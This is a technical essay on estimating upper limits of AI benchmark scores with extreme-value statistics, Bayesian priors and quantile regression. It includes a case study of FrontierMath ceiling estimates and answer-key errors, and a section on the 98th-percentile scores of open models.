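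A large λ strongly affects the endpoint. Under the earlier approximation for the five excesses, a shape of −0.34 gives an endpoint of about 89, and shapes closer to zero give higher ones. Choosing λ = 10 therefore nearly rules out a limit in the low eighties.

In 1999, Stuart Coles and Mark Dixon were addressing a different problem, which was that maximum likelihood does worse than probability-weighted moments in small samples. Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression*, report Coles and Dixon's explanation that the method of moments implicitly assumes a restricted range for the shape parameter ξ. Coles and Dixon build similar information into the likelihood by multiplying it by a penalty. In its usual form, the penalty is 1 for ξ ≤ 0, exp{−ξ/(1 − ξ)} for 0 < ξ < 1, and 0 for ξ ≥ 1.

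This guards against absurdly heavy tails but treats all short tails alike. On the twelve scores it would leave the spike untouched.

*Extremal Random Forests* (2022) uses a penalty that amounts to a normal prior on ξ with variance 1/(2λ), centred on a shape estimated from the whole dataset. This prior can favour short tails if its centre is negative. The spike remains in the penalized likelihood, because a normal distribution gives some weight to shapes below −1. Averaging over the posterior instead of looking for its peak avoids most of the problem, because the spike is narrow.

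Hydrologists have a prior based on experience. According to *Approximate Bayesian inference for analysis of spatio-temporal flood frequency data* (2019), Martins and Stedinger argued in 2000 that a beta distribution on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.122, is reasonable for floods. This is close to

π(ξ) ∝ (0.5 + ξ)^8 (0.5 − ξ)^5.

The flood study judged this prior slightly too informative for its data and used a wider one. For benchmark scores, the table shows that the prior's location is a bigger problem than its width.

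| Prior on ξ | Share below 0 | Share below −0.2 | Share below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDI with ξ ≥ −1 | 63% | 55% | 39% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 42% | 0% |
| Penalized complexity, λ = 10 | 50% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Martins and Stedinger | 21% | 0.8% | 0% |

A prior that gives 79 percent of its weight to positive shapes suits floods, which often have heavy tails, but a percentage score cannot have a positive shape. If the analyst discards the positive part, the rest of the prior is concentrated just below zero, where the endpoint is furthest away and hardest to estimate.

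### When the prior stops mattering

With enough data, reasonable priors lead to the same answer. Dombry, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) prove this for peaks over threshold in *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction*. The prior must be positive and continuous at the true shape ξ and meet some mild conditions elsewhere, as the Jeffreys, MDI and flat priors all do. The posterior then concentrates around the true parameters at the rate 1/√k and approaches a normal distribution. If the bias from the choice of threshold is negligible, a 95 percent interval for ξ contains the true value about 95 percent of the time.

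The theorems cover only shape parameters ξ above −1/2, the same boundary as for maximum likelihood. They also extend to extreme quantiles, values that a new observation has a very small chance of exceeding. The quantile result as stated does not include the endpoint, which is the limiting case where that chance is zero. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) proves that prediction intervals for future exceedances are also accurate in large samples, again for ξ above −1/2.

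By a rough calculation, five exceedances are far from this regime. If the true shape ξ is −0.2, the variance of its maximum-likelihood estimate is about 0.64/k, where k is the number of exceedances. The penalized complexity prior with λ = 10 has a variance of about 0.02, so it carries as much information about ξ as 32 exceedances. The flood prior carries as much as about 43. Only five teams scored above 70, so either prior would be more than six times as informative about ξ as the data.

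A prior can still matter with far more data than that. Moins and colleagues fitted 182 exceedances from a century of flow measurements on the Garonne in France. The choice of prior hardly changed their best estimates, but raising λ to 10 shortened the interval for the flood expected once in 1,000 years by about 20 percent. Fixing ξ at zero shortened it drastically, because most of the uncertainty about extreme floods came from the shape.

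### A prior on the endpoint itself

A regulator is likely to have opinions about the highest possible score but not about ξ. Writing the GPD in terms of ξ and the distance τ from the threshold to the endpoint, as in the earlier profile likelihood, lets the analyst choose separate priors for the endpoint, 70 + τ, and for ξ.

This form also shows what the standard priors imply about the endpoint. The Jeffreys, MDI and flat priors are all proportional to 1/σ when ξ is fixed. Since σ = |ξ|τ, they are also proportional to 1/τ at any fixed negative ξ, so they give equal weight to every doubling of the distance τ. Under these priors, an endpoint between 80 and 90 is as probable as one between 90 and 110, or one between 1,070 and 2,070. That makes them a poor choice for a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100.

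Scores are capped at 100, so the prior should give no weight to endpoints above 100. This also rules out every ξ of zero or more in the GPD. Any endpoint below the best score has zero likelihood, so a uniform prior from 70 to 100 gives the same posterior as one from 78 to 100.

Both limits are somewhat uncertain. Errors in the answer key could justify an upper limit of 96, and the endpoint of the teams' underlying success rates could be below 78 because of sampling noise. The calculations here ignore that noise, so the lower ends of their intervals are too high.

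### Conjugate priors for an upper bound

A prior is conjugate if the posterior belongs to the same family, so updating it only means changing a few numbers, which can be done without a computer. *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (Asai, 2023) derives several conjugate priors for estimating the minimum or maximum of a bounded quantity.

The simplest case is a uniform tail, with ξ = −1. A Pareto prior on the distance τ leads to a Pareto posterior. If the prior is proportional to 1/τ, the five excesses give

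P(τ > t) = (8/t)^5, for t above 8.

If we assume a uniform tail, the median endpoint is 79.2 and the 90 percent interval runs from 78.1 to 84.6. This interval is far narrower than any from a fit that estimates the shape parameter, and all the extra precision comes from the assumption.

A Pareto prior is awkward for benchmark scores because it has a lower limit and no upper one. The analyst has to cut it off at 100 separately, although here only about 0.1 percent of the posterior lies above the cap. The lower limit is more troublesome because Asai's updated lower limit is the larger of the prior's minimum and the observed maximum. An analyst who starts with a minimum of 90 will therefore estimate an endpoint of at least 90, even if a thousand teams score just under 80.

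Asai also treats an upper bound for the power distribution, whose density is αx^(α−1)/u^α between 0 and u. This distribution is a GPD in mirror image, so the bound u corresponds to the GPD's threshold, where a short-tailed GPD with ξ above −1 is densest. Using the power distribution for a short tail, such as that of the best scores, with u as the endpoint would assume that values get more common towards the limit whenever α is above 1. The two models agree only when α = 1, the uniform case.

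Another of Asai's results does carry over. If the endpoint is known, the distances from the scores to the endpoint follow a power distribution with α = 1/|ξ|, and a gamma prior on α is conjugate. Define

S(τ) = −Σ log(1 − y/τ), summed over the five excesses.

With a prior proportional to 1/α, the posterior for α is a gamma distribution with mean 5/S(τ). The mean is 1.3 for an endpoint of 80 and 5.6 for an endpoint of 100. These means correspond to shapes of −0.76 and −0.18, the same values the profile likelihood gave. The analyst can easily estimate either parameter once the other is known, but the twelve scores don't determine either one.

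Asai's formula for predicting new observations also needs a correction. In the uniform case, it limits the next excess to 9.6, or a score of 79.6. The derivation doesn't account for the fact that a new score above 78 would itself imply a higher endpoint. Correcting this removes the limit and gives the next team to score above 70 about a 7 percent chance of beating 79.6.

### Four priors, four answers

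Leaving both the endpoint and the shape open requires a numerical calculation, but a short one. With a uniform prior on ξ between −1 and 0, the average of the likelihood over ξ is exactly

τ^(−5) · (1/S + 3/S² + 6/S³ + 6/S⁴), where S = S(τ).

The posterior is this expression times the prior for the endpoint, evaluated on a grid from 78 to 100 and rescaled. For an endpoint of 80, S is 3.80 and the expression is 6.1 × 10^(−6). It falls to 1.8 × 10^(−6) at 90 and 0.9 × 10^(−6) at 100. The scores therefore support an endpoint of 80 about three times as strongly as one of 90, if every shape from −1 to 0 is equally plausible beforehand.

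The table compares four priors. Three treat every endpoint from 78 to 100 as equally probable and differ only in their prior on the shape ξ. The other, labelled "log-uniform", uses the standard priors' 1/τ weighting, cut off at 100. The row with λ = 10 uses the negative half of a Laplace distribution, with density 10e^(−10|ξ|), which Moins and colleagues recommend as a good approximation to the penalized complexity prior. Brackets contain 90 percent intervals.

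| Prior for endpoint | Prior for ξ | Endpoint before the data | Endpoint after the data | Chance it exceeds 90, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | Uniform, −1 to 0 | 85.5 (78.5 to 98.1) | 81.5 (78.3 to 94.5) | 31%, 12% |
| Uniform | Uniform, −1 to 0 | 89.0 (79.1 to 98.9) | 83.4 (78.5 to 97.1) | 45%, 22% |
| Uniform | Uniform, −0.5 to 0 | 89.0 (79.1 to 98.9) | 88.8 (80.7 to 98.6) | 45%, 43% |
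| Uniform | λ = 10 | 89.0 (79.1 to 98.9) | 92.5 (82.1 to 99.3) | 45%, 64% |

When ξ can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0, the posterior is almost the same as the prior. The median moves by 0.2 points and the interval shrinks by about a tenth. An estimate of 88.8, with a 90 percent interval from 80.7 to 98.6, would therefore mostly reflect the assumption that the endpoint lies between 78 and 100.

In the other rows, the endpoint moves in a direction that depends on the shape prior. Allowing shapes down to −1 pulls it towards the best score. A prior that strongly favours ξ = 0 pushes it close to the cap, because an almost exponential tail with a mean excess of 4.8 would otherwise extend past 100. The same five excesses halve the probability of an endpoint above 90 under one prior and raise it by two fifths under another.

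The restriction to shapes above −1/2 is especially important here because, with a uniform prior from −1 to 0, 59 percent of the posterior for ξ lies below −1/2. The Jeffreys prior would exclude those values, and the large-sample theory does not cover them.

The scores contain some evidence about which prior fits better. Their likelihood, averaged over the prior, is about four times as high with the uniform shape prior from −1 to 0 as with λ = 10, a modest advantage that a reasonable prior opinion could outweigh. The ratio between the two uniform shape priors is only 1.2.

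The upper limit also matters. Lowering it from 100 to 96 reduces the median with λ = 10 from 92.5 to 90.0. With the uniform prior from −1 to 0, the median falls only from 83.4 to 82.9, because less of that posterior was close to the limit.

### Where a defensible prior could come from

The best argument for still using a prior is that the alternatives also depend on assumptions. Forbidding shapes below −1 acts as a prior, and so does the restricted range required for probability-weighted moments. A stated prior at least lets two analysts see why they disagree. If one gives a 12 percent chance of an endpoint above 90 and the other gives 64 percent, the table shows that the gap comes from their assumptions about ξ and about distances to the endpoint. The case for using the cap is even clearer, since it removes impossible answers and has no drawback.

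Stating an assumption doesn't make it well founded. With five exceedances, the answer to the regulator's question about 90 percent depends on the prior, and a single interval would hide this. It would be more honest to report results under several priors chosen before the scores arrive. Choosing them in advance would also stop an analyst from trying priors until one gave a convenient ceiling.

A narrower prior would need evidence from outside the study. Northrop and Attalides distinguish formal rules from priors based on an expert's knowledge or on wider experience of the quantity, and cite the flood prior as an example of the latter. Elicitation has no comparable record of fitted shapes. A regulator could start one by commissioning the same kind of twelve-team study on many benchmarks. Twenty studies with five exceedances each would supply 100, enough to estimate a common shape of −0.2 with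 a standard error of about 0.08. The pooled estimate would help only if the benchmarks shared a shape, and five exceedances from each would be too few to check this.

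## FrontierMath: a ceiling estimated in October 2025 and what followed

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated a ceiling for FrontierMath, and a year of further results followed. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counts the problems that models have ever solved and extrapolates how that count grows with more attempts, rather than using extreme-value theory.

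FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, whose answers a program can check. The answers are typically large integers or complicated exact expressions, so a model hardly ever gets one right by guessing. The October 2025 estimate covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate level to exploratory research, and excludes the harder Tier 4. The best score on a single run at the time was 29 percent.

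### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times and calculated pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N runs. The gain from each doubling of N shrank as N grew. The same happened over 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web. Some earlier experiments had found that pass@N grows in proportion to log N, which would mean that every doubling adds the same number of points and the share eventually reaches 100 percent.

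| Runs (N) | GPT-5: pass@N | Gain in points | ChatGPT Agent: pass@N | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

In both series, each gain is about 1 point smaller than the one before. If that continues for GPT-5, going from 32 to 64 runs adds 0.5 points and further runs add nothing, which gives a ceiling of about 47 percent. Epoch rounded this to "below 50%". The same rule gives ChatGPT Agent further gains of 3, 2 and 1 points, for a ceiling of about 55 percent.

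As a check, Epoch picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none, but ten problems are a small sample. Even if GPT-5 were certain to solve 31 of the 125 within 100 attempts, a random ten would miss all 31 about one time in twenty. Those 31 problems would make up 11 percent of the benchmark. Epoch also points out that problems a model rarely solves are hard to tell from problems it can't solve. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it needs 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct solution.

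### From one model to all of them

Epoch then pooled all 127 runs it had, from several developers' models. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems had solutions from at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group had solved.

ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, which Epoch attributes to web search because no other system in the pool had it. If that is right, adding search helped more than raising GPT-5's runs from 8 to 32, so a ceiling estimated for a model without search is a poor guide to how the same model would score with it.

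To estimate a ceiling, Epoch started from 57 percent and added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no good way to extrapolate the other models' results, so it assumed that further runs of them would add as much as further runs of ChatGPT Agent, another 6 points. The total of 70 percent is deliberately generous because it assumes that the gains don't overlap. Epoch allowed a further 10 percent for faulty problems and concluded that the models of the time probably couldn't solve about 20 percent of the benchmark.

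### Other curves through the same points

The extrapolation assumes that gains shrink by a constant amount, but they might instead shrink by a constant proportion. For ChatGPT Agent, multiplying each gain by 0.834 produces 6.9, 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 points, which matches the observed gains at least as well as subtracting 1 point each time. The remaining gains would then total 20 points instead of 6, raising the ceiling from 55 to 69 percent.

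A simple model gives some reason to prefer the proportional rule. Suppose that among the solvable problems, the share with a chance of success below p on any one run is proportional to p^b when p is small. After N runs, the share of solvable problems still unsolved is roughly proportional to N^(−b), so each doubling of N multiplies it by 2^(−b). A factor of 0.834 corresponds to b = 0.26. The exponent b describes how success rates are distributed near zero, just as α in the tail (1 − x)^α describes how scores are distributed near the top. The estimated ceiling again depends on the shape of a tail, which the data barely determine.

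For GPT-5, the proportional rule has a factor of about 0.73 and gives a ceiling of 50 percent, close to Epoch's. But adding up the gains for all the models, as Epoch did, produces a total of 57 + 4 + 20 + 20, or 101 percent, which is above the maximum possible score and so sets no useful limit.

Epoch concedes in a footnote that a very slow but unbounded curve could also fit, such as one that grows like log(log N). One example is

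pass@N ≈ 28.8 + 9.7 × ln(1 + log₂ N),

which comes within 0.8 points of all six GPT-5 figures. It gives 52 percent after about 1,000 runs and 58 percent after a million. (The formula would eventually pass 100 percent, but only after an absurd number of runs.) Nobody will run GPT-5 a million times on this benchmark, so the difference between this curve and one that stops at 50 matters little in practice. The choice between 55 and 69 percent for ChatGPT Agent matters more, because a few hundred runs would start to separate the two.

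### Faults in 43 percent of the problems

The allowance of 10 percent for faulty problems looked cautious in 2025. According to Epoch AI, second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 5 percent of problems. By October 2025 Epoch was citing an original estimate of 7 percent and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent.

According to a report in the Chinese technology press, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to review each one. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that this process had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

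The final count was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the version released on 12 June 2026 corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5. Together these make up 43 percent of the original 300 problems, of which 290 were private and ten public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that models rank in a similar order on version 2 but all score higher.

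If the key rejects the correct answer to a share e of the problems, even a perfect solver scores only 1 − e, which is 57 percent for e = 0.43. Epoch AI allows for this when it combines 59 benchmarks into a single index of model ability. It rescales the scores so that the highest possible one becomes 1:

rescaled score = score/(1 − e).

The table applies the correction to version 1 scores on Tiers 1 to 3. The end-of-2025 score comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and GPT-5.4 Pro's score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

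| Result on version 1 | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run, October 2025 | 29% | 51% |
| Best score at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 88% |
| All models together, October 2025 | 57% | 100% |

The correction assumes that models never get credit for a faulty problem. If they sometimes give the incorrect answer listed in the key, the rescaled scores are too high.

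An extreme-value fit would not reveal this kind of limit. Dividing every score by the same number also divides the threshold, scale and endpoint by that number, but leaves the shape ξ unchanged. A fitted endpoint of 90 for the twelve teams would look the same whether the answer key or the model caused it.

### Had the models already solved every sound problem?

As the last row of the table shows, models had solved 57 percent of the problems by October 2025, the same percentage as were sound. The private set contained between 162 and 172 sound problems, depending on how many of the ten public problems were faulty, and models had solved 165. If all 165 were sound, models had already solved at least 96 percent of the problems that a correct solver could get marked right.

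In that case, the curves flattened mainly because few sound problems were left for the models to solve, rather than because of limits in their mathematical ability. A problem that is too hard looks the same in a pass@N curve as one with a wrong answer key, since repeated attempts are never marked correct on either.

But equal totals don't prove that the solved problems and the sound problems were the same ones. A model can be marked correct on a faulty problem if it guesses the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, or makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. Suppose 30 of the 165 solved problems were faulty. The models would then have solved 135 of roughly 166 sound problems, or 81 percent, leaving about 31 unsolved.

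The overlap between models favours the first explanation. Of the 165 problems, 140 had solutions from at least two groups of runs. When different models independently reach the same large integer as the answer key, the key is probably right. Agreement would be misleading only if the models and the problem's author made the same mistake or read the question the same way.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved 17 of the tier's 48 private problems, or 35 percent, after a run by GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch later put the share of flawed problems in Tier 4 at 40 percent, which limits scores to about 60 percent. Models therefore still had sound Tier 4 problems left to solve, and they may also have failed on some of the harder sound problems in Tier 3.

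Errors in the answer key were probably the main reason the curve flattened, but the published totals aren't enough to determine how much they contributed. That would require comparing the list of 165 solved problems with the list of 128 faulty ones. If almost none of the solved problems needed correction, the models had reached the highest total the key allowed. If dozens did, many sound problems were still beyond them. Epoch could also run GPT-5 and the other 2025 models repeatedly on version 2. If together they solved nearly all the corrected problems, that would show that the errors had limited their earlier total.

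Epoch's estimate of a ceiling below 70 percent on version 1 was almost certainly right, since even a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57 percent. But its explanation was wrong. Epoch attributed 10 points of the shortfall from 100 percent to faults in the benchmark and 20 to difficulty, when faults alone accounted for about 43.

### Ninety-four percent on a different version

The best FrontierMath score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd doesn't name the version, but the 94 percent must refer to version 2, because a model could have reached that score on version 1 only by reproducing most of the errors in its answer key.

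Todd's figure of 94 percent most likely refers to Tiers 1 to 3 of version 2, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 87 percent when Epoch released that version in June. It is not a Tier 4 score, because Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so 38 correct answers give 93 percent and 39 give 95. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98 percent.

The 40 percent score and the later one used different answer keys, so they aren't directly comparable. Adjusted for faulty problems, the score at the end of 2025 was about 71 percent. By that calculation, about 31 points of the apparent rise came from correcting the benchmark and 23 from better models. Models still improved quickly on the remaining problems, with the best model's error rate falling from about 29 percent to 6 percent.

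The 94 percent score doesn't by itself refute the ceiling, which was stated for the models of October 2025. Newer models achieved that score on a corrected benchmark. Like the ultimate records in athletics, the ceiling was conditional on the state of the art. Epoch expected further training to raise scores and projected that a model would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026.

A fair test of the estimate would run the 2025 models on version 2. If 10 percent of the original problems were faulty, a ceiling of 70 percent of all problems equals 70/90, or 78 percent, of the sound ones. If the 2025 models could solve more than 78 percent of version 2, Epoch underestimated them. And if the 165 problems they had solved were all sound, they had passed 78 percent before Epoch published the estimate.

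Models also passed a limit that Epoch had suggested without fitting a curve. Epoch's website once warned that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, as henry recounts. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, models had solved three of its problems across all their runs. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician at Marquette University who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

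### What totals leave out

Epoch's estimate used more information than any of the extreme-value fits, because it recorded the result on each problem. The GPT-5 runs show how much this adds. Suppose GPT-5 solves a given problem with probability p on each run, independently of the other problems. The expected gain from a second run is then the sum over all problems of

[1 − (1 − p)²] − p = p(1 − p),

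which is also the variance of the number solved in a single run. The observed gain of 5.4 points is about 16 problems, so the standard deviation is 4 problems, or 1.4 percentage points. The best of 32 runs should therefore score only about 32 percent.

The upper endpoint of a single run's score is the share of problems the model has a nonzero chance of solving, because a run with perfect luck would solve all of them. Pass@N approaches the same limit as N grows. GPT-5 had solved 46 percent of the problems at least once, so its endpoint is at least 46 percent. An analyst with only the total scores from the 32 runs would see them bunched around 29 percent and could not tell that the endpoint was so far above them. In practice, a single run will never reach the endpoint. It measures how many problems the model can solve at all, and a regulator may care more about how often the model solves them.

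The same applies to teams. The best of the twelve teams answered 156 of the 200 questions correctly, and the second best answered 152. Together, the twelve solved 78 percent of the questions if the other teams solved only questions that the best team also solved, but 100 percent if the second-best team solved all 44 that the best team missed. The twelve scores, and every endpoint estimate based on them, are the same in both cases.

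In the second case, a combined system might score far above 78, though it would have to select the correct team's answer to each question. Pooled scores are also uninformative on a multiple-choice test, because enough random guesses will include the right answer to every question. FrontierMath avoids this problem because it isn't multiple-choice.

Results on individual problems also show how much of a higher score comes from solving new problems and how much from solving, in one run, more of the problems that models had solved before. In the run mentioned earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 Tier 4 problems, of which 11 had been solved before by models and 4 were new. The rise in the best score from 19 to 31 percent doesn't show this breakdown.

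OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Comparing scores on the two groups can help detect leaked questions. On Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent and 55 percent, respectively. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, so the results give no clear sign that access inflated the scores.

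The most useful check would have been to compare the answers marked wrong. Epoch had dozens of attempts by different models at each of the 125 unsolved problems. If several models repeatedly give the same large integer and the answer key has a different one, a mathematician should check the key. The models might share a mistake, but they are extremely unlikely to match by chance. This check would not have found every fault, since an ambiguous question can produce scattered answers, but it could have shown in 2025 that an allowance of 10 percent was too low.

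Recording all this takes a regulator almost no extra work. Twelve teams answering 200 questions each produce 2,400 answers, which the evaluators must mark anyway to calculate the twelve scores.

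## Thousands of open models: estimating a high quantile instead of the endpoint

An analyst who has only total scores can estimate a high quantile more easily than the endpoint of their distribution. One such quantile is the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 percent of attempts exceed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate it in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* to find out what benchmark score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training computation. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a large body of text.

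They used results for about 5,000 models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download, and evaluated about 2,000 more themselves. (The abstract gives 2,000 and the main text 2,400, but the counts by model family add up to 1,346.) Most of these models are post-trained, which means that someone trained an existing base model further. At least 633 of those on the leaderboard build on a single base model, Llama-3-8B. Their makers resemble elicitation teams that all start from the same model, although not all of them were trying to raise these particular scores.

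### Fitting the 98th percentile

Ordinary regression fits a curve through the average score at each level of computation. Quantile regression moves the curve up by penalising misses unequally. For the 98th percentile, a score r above the curve adds 0.98r to the total penalty, and a score r below it adds 0.02r.

To see why this works, suppose the analyst raises the whole curve slightly. For each unit of movement, each score above the curve reduces the total loss by 0.98, and each score below it adds 0.02. The decreases and increases balance when 2 percent of the scores are above the curve and 98 percent are below.

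Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve that rises with computation and then levels off:

q(z) = y₀ + L/[1 + e^(−(a + bz))],

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training. The curve starts near y₀ and flattens out at y₀ + L, which cannot exceed 1. This plateau is the limit of the 98th percentile as computation grows, so individual models can still score above it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use a similar S-shaped curve in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to relate a model's general ability to its scores.

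The table shows the fitted 98th percentile for models pre-trained with 10^24 operations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

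Further training matters more on MATH Level 5 and IFEval than on MMLU-Pro. The developers' original base models already scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the other two, so a regulator who tested only the base model would have badly underestimated the scores others could reach on those two by training it further.

### Testing the curve on later models

A high quantile has a practical advantage over an endpoint, because later results can show that an estimate was too high as well as too low. If an estimate of the 98th percentile is right, about 2 percent of new models should exceed it. If none do, the estimate was probably too high.

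Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next, using only the range of computation that both periods covered. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models at or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent.

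That result is weak evidence that the curve is accurate. The curve is meant to have 2 percent of models above it, so an error of 2 points means that either none or 4 percent were. A useless curve fixed at a score of 100 percent would also have an error of 2 points, since every model would be below it. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve's average error was 2.2 points, slightly worse than the fixed curve's 2.0.

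The quantile penalty is a better test because it also counts how far the scores fall below the curve. On later models, the S-shaped curve had an average penalty of 0.0049, against 0.0062 for a constant that ignored computation. A more flexible rising curve did no better, at 0.0049. These results support using a simple curve to predict scores from computation, but they don't show that exactly 2 percent of future models will exceed that curve.

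Zhang and colleagues also fitted the simple curve to a selected subset of the models, and recovered nearly the same results with about 20 percent of the evaluation budget, and with 5 percent on GPQA and MuSR.

### Where the boundary moved

The MATH Level 5 curve kept rising. Too many later models scored above it, especially in the first test, and so did several of the newer models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated themselves. Most of the improvement came from models with a lot of pre-training. The IFEval curve also moved early on, but by less.

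In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues fitted the 98th percentile as a function of model size and release date, using the older and newer results together. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimate rose from 3 percent at the earliest date to 94 percent at the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro.

A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10^24 operations, the amount in the earlier table. The two estimates are close for MMLU-Pro, at 52 and 56 percent, but they are 94 and 54 percent for MATH Level 5, so the earlier figure was badly out of date for the newest models. A high quantile, like an endpoint, depends on the methods of its time.

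Some of the rise in mathematics scores could come from models having been trained on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues looked for this on another mathematics test, AIME 2025, by checking whether models released after the test did better on it than their scores on an older test predicted. They found no clear sign of this in 90 models, but their check could have missed a modest effect.

### Why not use the maximum?

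Zhang and colleagues avoided using the highest observed score for two main reasons. It tends to rise as more people submit models, even if the models are no better on average. It can also depend on a single odd result. One model built on the small Llama-3.2-1B, named Benchmaxx, which suggests it was tuned for benchmarks, scored 83 percent on BBH and 48 percent on MATH Level 5. The next best models with the same base scored 36 and 8 percent.

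An estimated upper endpoint for that group would have to be at least 83 percent on BBH. In quantile regression, Benchmaxx counts as one model above the curve, and it would raise the curve by the same amount if it had scored 50. Zhang and colleagues did not establish why its scores were so high. They argue that a real improvement usually spreads to other models, whereas an unusually high score from a single model may come from overfitting or leaked questions.

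Economists ran into the same problem when estimating the most that a firm can produce from given inputs. A standard method estimates this maximum as the highest output among firms that used no more of any input. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010), in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory*, call this estimator "very non-robust to extremes". They develop alternatives based on high quantiles, which allow a few firms to lie above the estimated maximum, and apply them to French post offices.

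### The 99th percentile of the twelve scores

With thousands of models, an analyst can estimate the 98th percentile without modeling the tail. Twelve scores are too few for that, because the quantile penalty is smallest at the best score, 78, for every level above 11/12, including the 98th and 99th percentiles. An estimate above 78 requires a GPD or some other model of the tail.

Let p_u be the share of scores above the threshold u. Under the GPD, the chance that a score exceeds x is p_u[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to p and solving for x gives the score that a share p of teams exceed:

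x_p = u + (σ/ξ)[(p/p_u)^(−ξ) − 1].

For negative ξ, we can again use τ, the distance from the threshold to the endpoint:

x_p = u + τ[1 − (p/p_u)^|ξ|].

As p approaches zero, the square bracket approaches 1 and x_p approaches the endpoint.

Take ξ = −0.2, for which the earlier fit put the endpoint at about 95.1, so τ is 25.1. Five of the twelve teams scored above 70, so p_u = 5/12 = 0.417. For the 99th percentile p is 0.01, and p/p_u is 0.024. Raising 0.024 to the power 0.2 gives 0.474. The 99th percentile is therefore

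70 + 25.1 × (1 − 0.474) = 83.2.

The table repeats the calculation for other shapes and percentiles.

| Fixed ξ | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 76.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| −0.5 | 75.7 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| −0.2 | 76.2 | 83.2 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| 0 | 76.9 | 87.9 | 110.0 | None |

The 90th percentile hardly depends on the shape parameter ξ, because it lies among the observed scores. The 99th percentile varies by about 10 points, while the endpoint ranges from 78 to infinity. When |ξ| is smaller, the endpoint is further away, but the 99th percentile lies a smaller fraction of the way to it, so the two effects partly cancel.

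The same cancellation reduces the standard error. If we also have to estimate ξ and its true value is −0.2, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 5 points for the 99th percentile, compared with the 35 found earlier for the endpoint. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 120 exceedances, compared with 6,000 for the endpoint.

A regulator who wants to know whether teams could reach 90 percent can get only a partial answer from the fit. Even with an exponential tail, each new team has an estimated 0.65 percent chance of exceeding 90. If the true mean excess were one standard error higher than the observed 4.8, that chance would be 2.3 percent. These figures apply to measured scores, which are partly due to luck because the test has 200 questions.

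### One chance in thirteen

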